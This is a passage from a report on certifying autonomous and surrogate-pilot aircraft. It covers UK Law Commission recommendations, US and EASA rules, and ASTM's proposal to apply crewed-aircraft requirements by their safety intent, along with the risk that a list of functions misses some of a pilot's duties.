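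The report keeps the legal distinction under which a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. If an agent makes every decision from take-off to landing while a person watches and could change the aircraft's course, the flight is remotely piloted and that person is the remote pilot. According to the Law Commission's earlier consultation, *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), an aircraft that flies home by a set procedure after losing its link does not become autonomous either.

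A company could therefore use a surrogate pilot for years without seeking approval for an autonomous flight. The person watching would be legally responsible, and under the Commission's recommendations the remote pilot of a passenger flight would need a licence and would have most of an airline captain's duties. Because those duties fall on a human, they do not help an assessor decide whether the agent's rules are good.

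The Commission recommends moving some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator on flights where nobody can intervene, but it found too many unknowns to recommend where the rest should go. It also found that Britain has no technical specifications for certifying an uncrewed aircraft. The regulations apply whichever existing airworthiness requirements are "applicable", and nobody has settled which ones are. The Commission expected new international standards, due to apply from 26 November 2026, to fill part of this gap, though they concern remotely piloted aircraft.

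The report is advice, and the government had a year to respond in full. Meanwhile, operators of medium-risk drone flights can apply to the CAA with a risk assessment for the particular operation, using a method the CAA introduced in April 2025.

| Text | Latest known status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | In force | A human pilot who keeps the drone in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
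| US Part 108 | Under review, December 2026 | Requirements for the aircraft, the operator and the operation |
| US Part 23 | In force | Safety outcomes and working functions, often in words that assume a pilot |
| EASA's AI proposals | Not final, September 2026 | A stated function, stated limits, and evidence for both |
| Law Commission report | Recommendations, May 2026 | Safety equivalent to crewed flight, and a responsible person or operator |

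Part 107 requires a human, and the others require functions, outcomes or both. None of them makes approval depend on software making the same choices as a pilot.

### ASTM's safety-intent proposal

That leaves the question of how to handle existing requirements that mention a pilot. In a May 2025 white paper by Cook and colleagues, a group convened by ASTM, which publishes industry standards, proposed applying each requirement in Part 23 according to its safety intent, meaning the outcome it was written to secure.

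Their method has three steps. An engineer identifies the hazard behind the requirement and the outcome that would prevent it, sets specific criteria for achieving that outcome, and chooses tests or analyses to show that the criteria have been met. For example, one requirement is that a pilot must be able to control the aircraft without exceptional skill or strength. The intent is to keep the aircraft reliably within its limits. For an uncrewed aircraft, the manufacturer could show through analysis and flight test that the automatic controls make suitable inputs across the range of conditions. Similarly, the intent of requiring a fire extinguisher within the pilot's reach is to ensure that a fire can be put out, so an automatic system could meet it.

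Cook and colleagues sorted the requirements that mention or imply a crew. About 41% concern information passing between people and the aircraft, 22% concern aerodynamics, and 9% concern emergencies on board. Cook and colleagues conclude that the existing requirements can apply to many kinds of uncrewed aircraft without new legislation, though the FAA might add special conditions in some cases.

They also reject the popular shortcut of making every safety target ten times stricter when there is no pilot on board. Instead, they reclassify each failure. Suppose a failure counts as minor because a pilot would easily deal with it, so it may occur once in 1,000 hours. Without a pilot, it might destroy the aircraft, and the limit for that in their example is once in 10 million hours. The target for this failure becomes 10,000 times stricter, while targets for failures in which the pilot made no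 difference stay the same. By the rule of three, showing directly that the failure meets its target would then take 30 million event-free hours instead of 3,000.

This approach is sensible for requirements about stability or control linkage strength, where the pilot's presence hardly matters. It also avoids making software copy human methods for no reason. But Cook and colleagues' proposal covers only aircraft design. It leaves out operational approval, pilot qualifications, and command authority, where most of a surrogate pilot's decisions belong. Eight of the nine contributors came from industry, including two from Wisk and two from Reliable Robotics, companies that would benefit if the FAA could certify such aircraft under existing rules.

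### Functions that nobody listed

The most serious objection is that a pilot does more than a list of functions can include. Part 23 assumes a pilot who will perform the duties it names and also deal with problems nobody foresaw. An engineer who replaces the pilot with 200 functions can test every one and still miss a function that was left off the list. On United 232, that function would have been steering with the engines. On an ordinary flight, it might be noticing that a stored holding pattern is wrong.

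Cook and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "the specific difficulty" is to demonstrate that the list of functions is complete and correct, given how many combinations of circumstances an aircraft can meet, and that the industry has no guidelines for doing so. The safety analysis has the same gap, because engineers can reclassify a failure only if they know that a pilot used to deal with it.

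Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, specialists mostly from NASA, give evidence in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the gap is large. They cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. An engineer who listed functions from the manuals would therefore have missed the faults in about a quarter of the incidents. Neogi and colleagues expect the new electric aircraft they studied to keep relying on people for this kind of resilience for the foreseeable future.

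The white paper's contributors argue that operating rules provide a second check, because before an aircraft enters service, a regulator has to decide whether its functions are adequate for the flights it will make. They also recommend methods for finding missing functions, including breaking down normal and off-nominal operations and analysing how control of the whole system could fail.

These checks would find some of the gaps, but operating rules also rely on a pilot's judgement. The main American rules let the pilot in command break any of them as far as an emergency requires, and that permission is hard to turn into a function with a pass mark. Cook and colleagues leave linking the list of functions to the operating rules for future work.

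An applicant could still use the safety-intent method if they supported the list with its own evidence in the assurance case. Engineers could collect interventions from ordinary flights, hold some back, and count how many of those correspond to a function on the list. If 3 out of 200 do not, the engineers have three functions to consider adding and can estimate that roughly 1.5% of such interventions fall outside the list. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many of those interventions prevented an accident, which accident records do not show.
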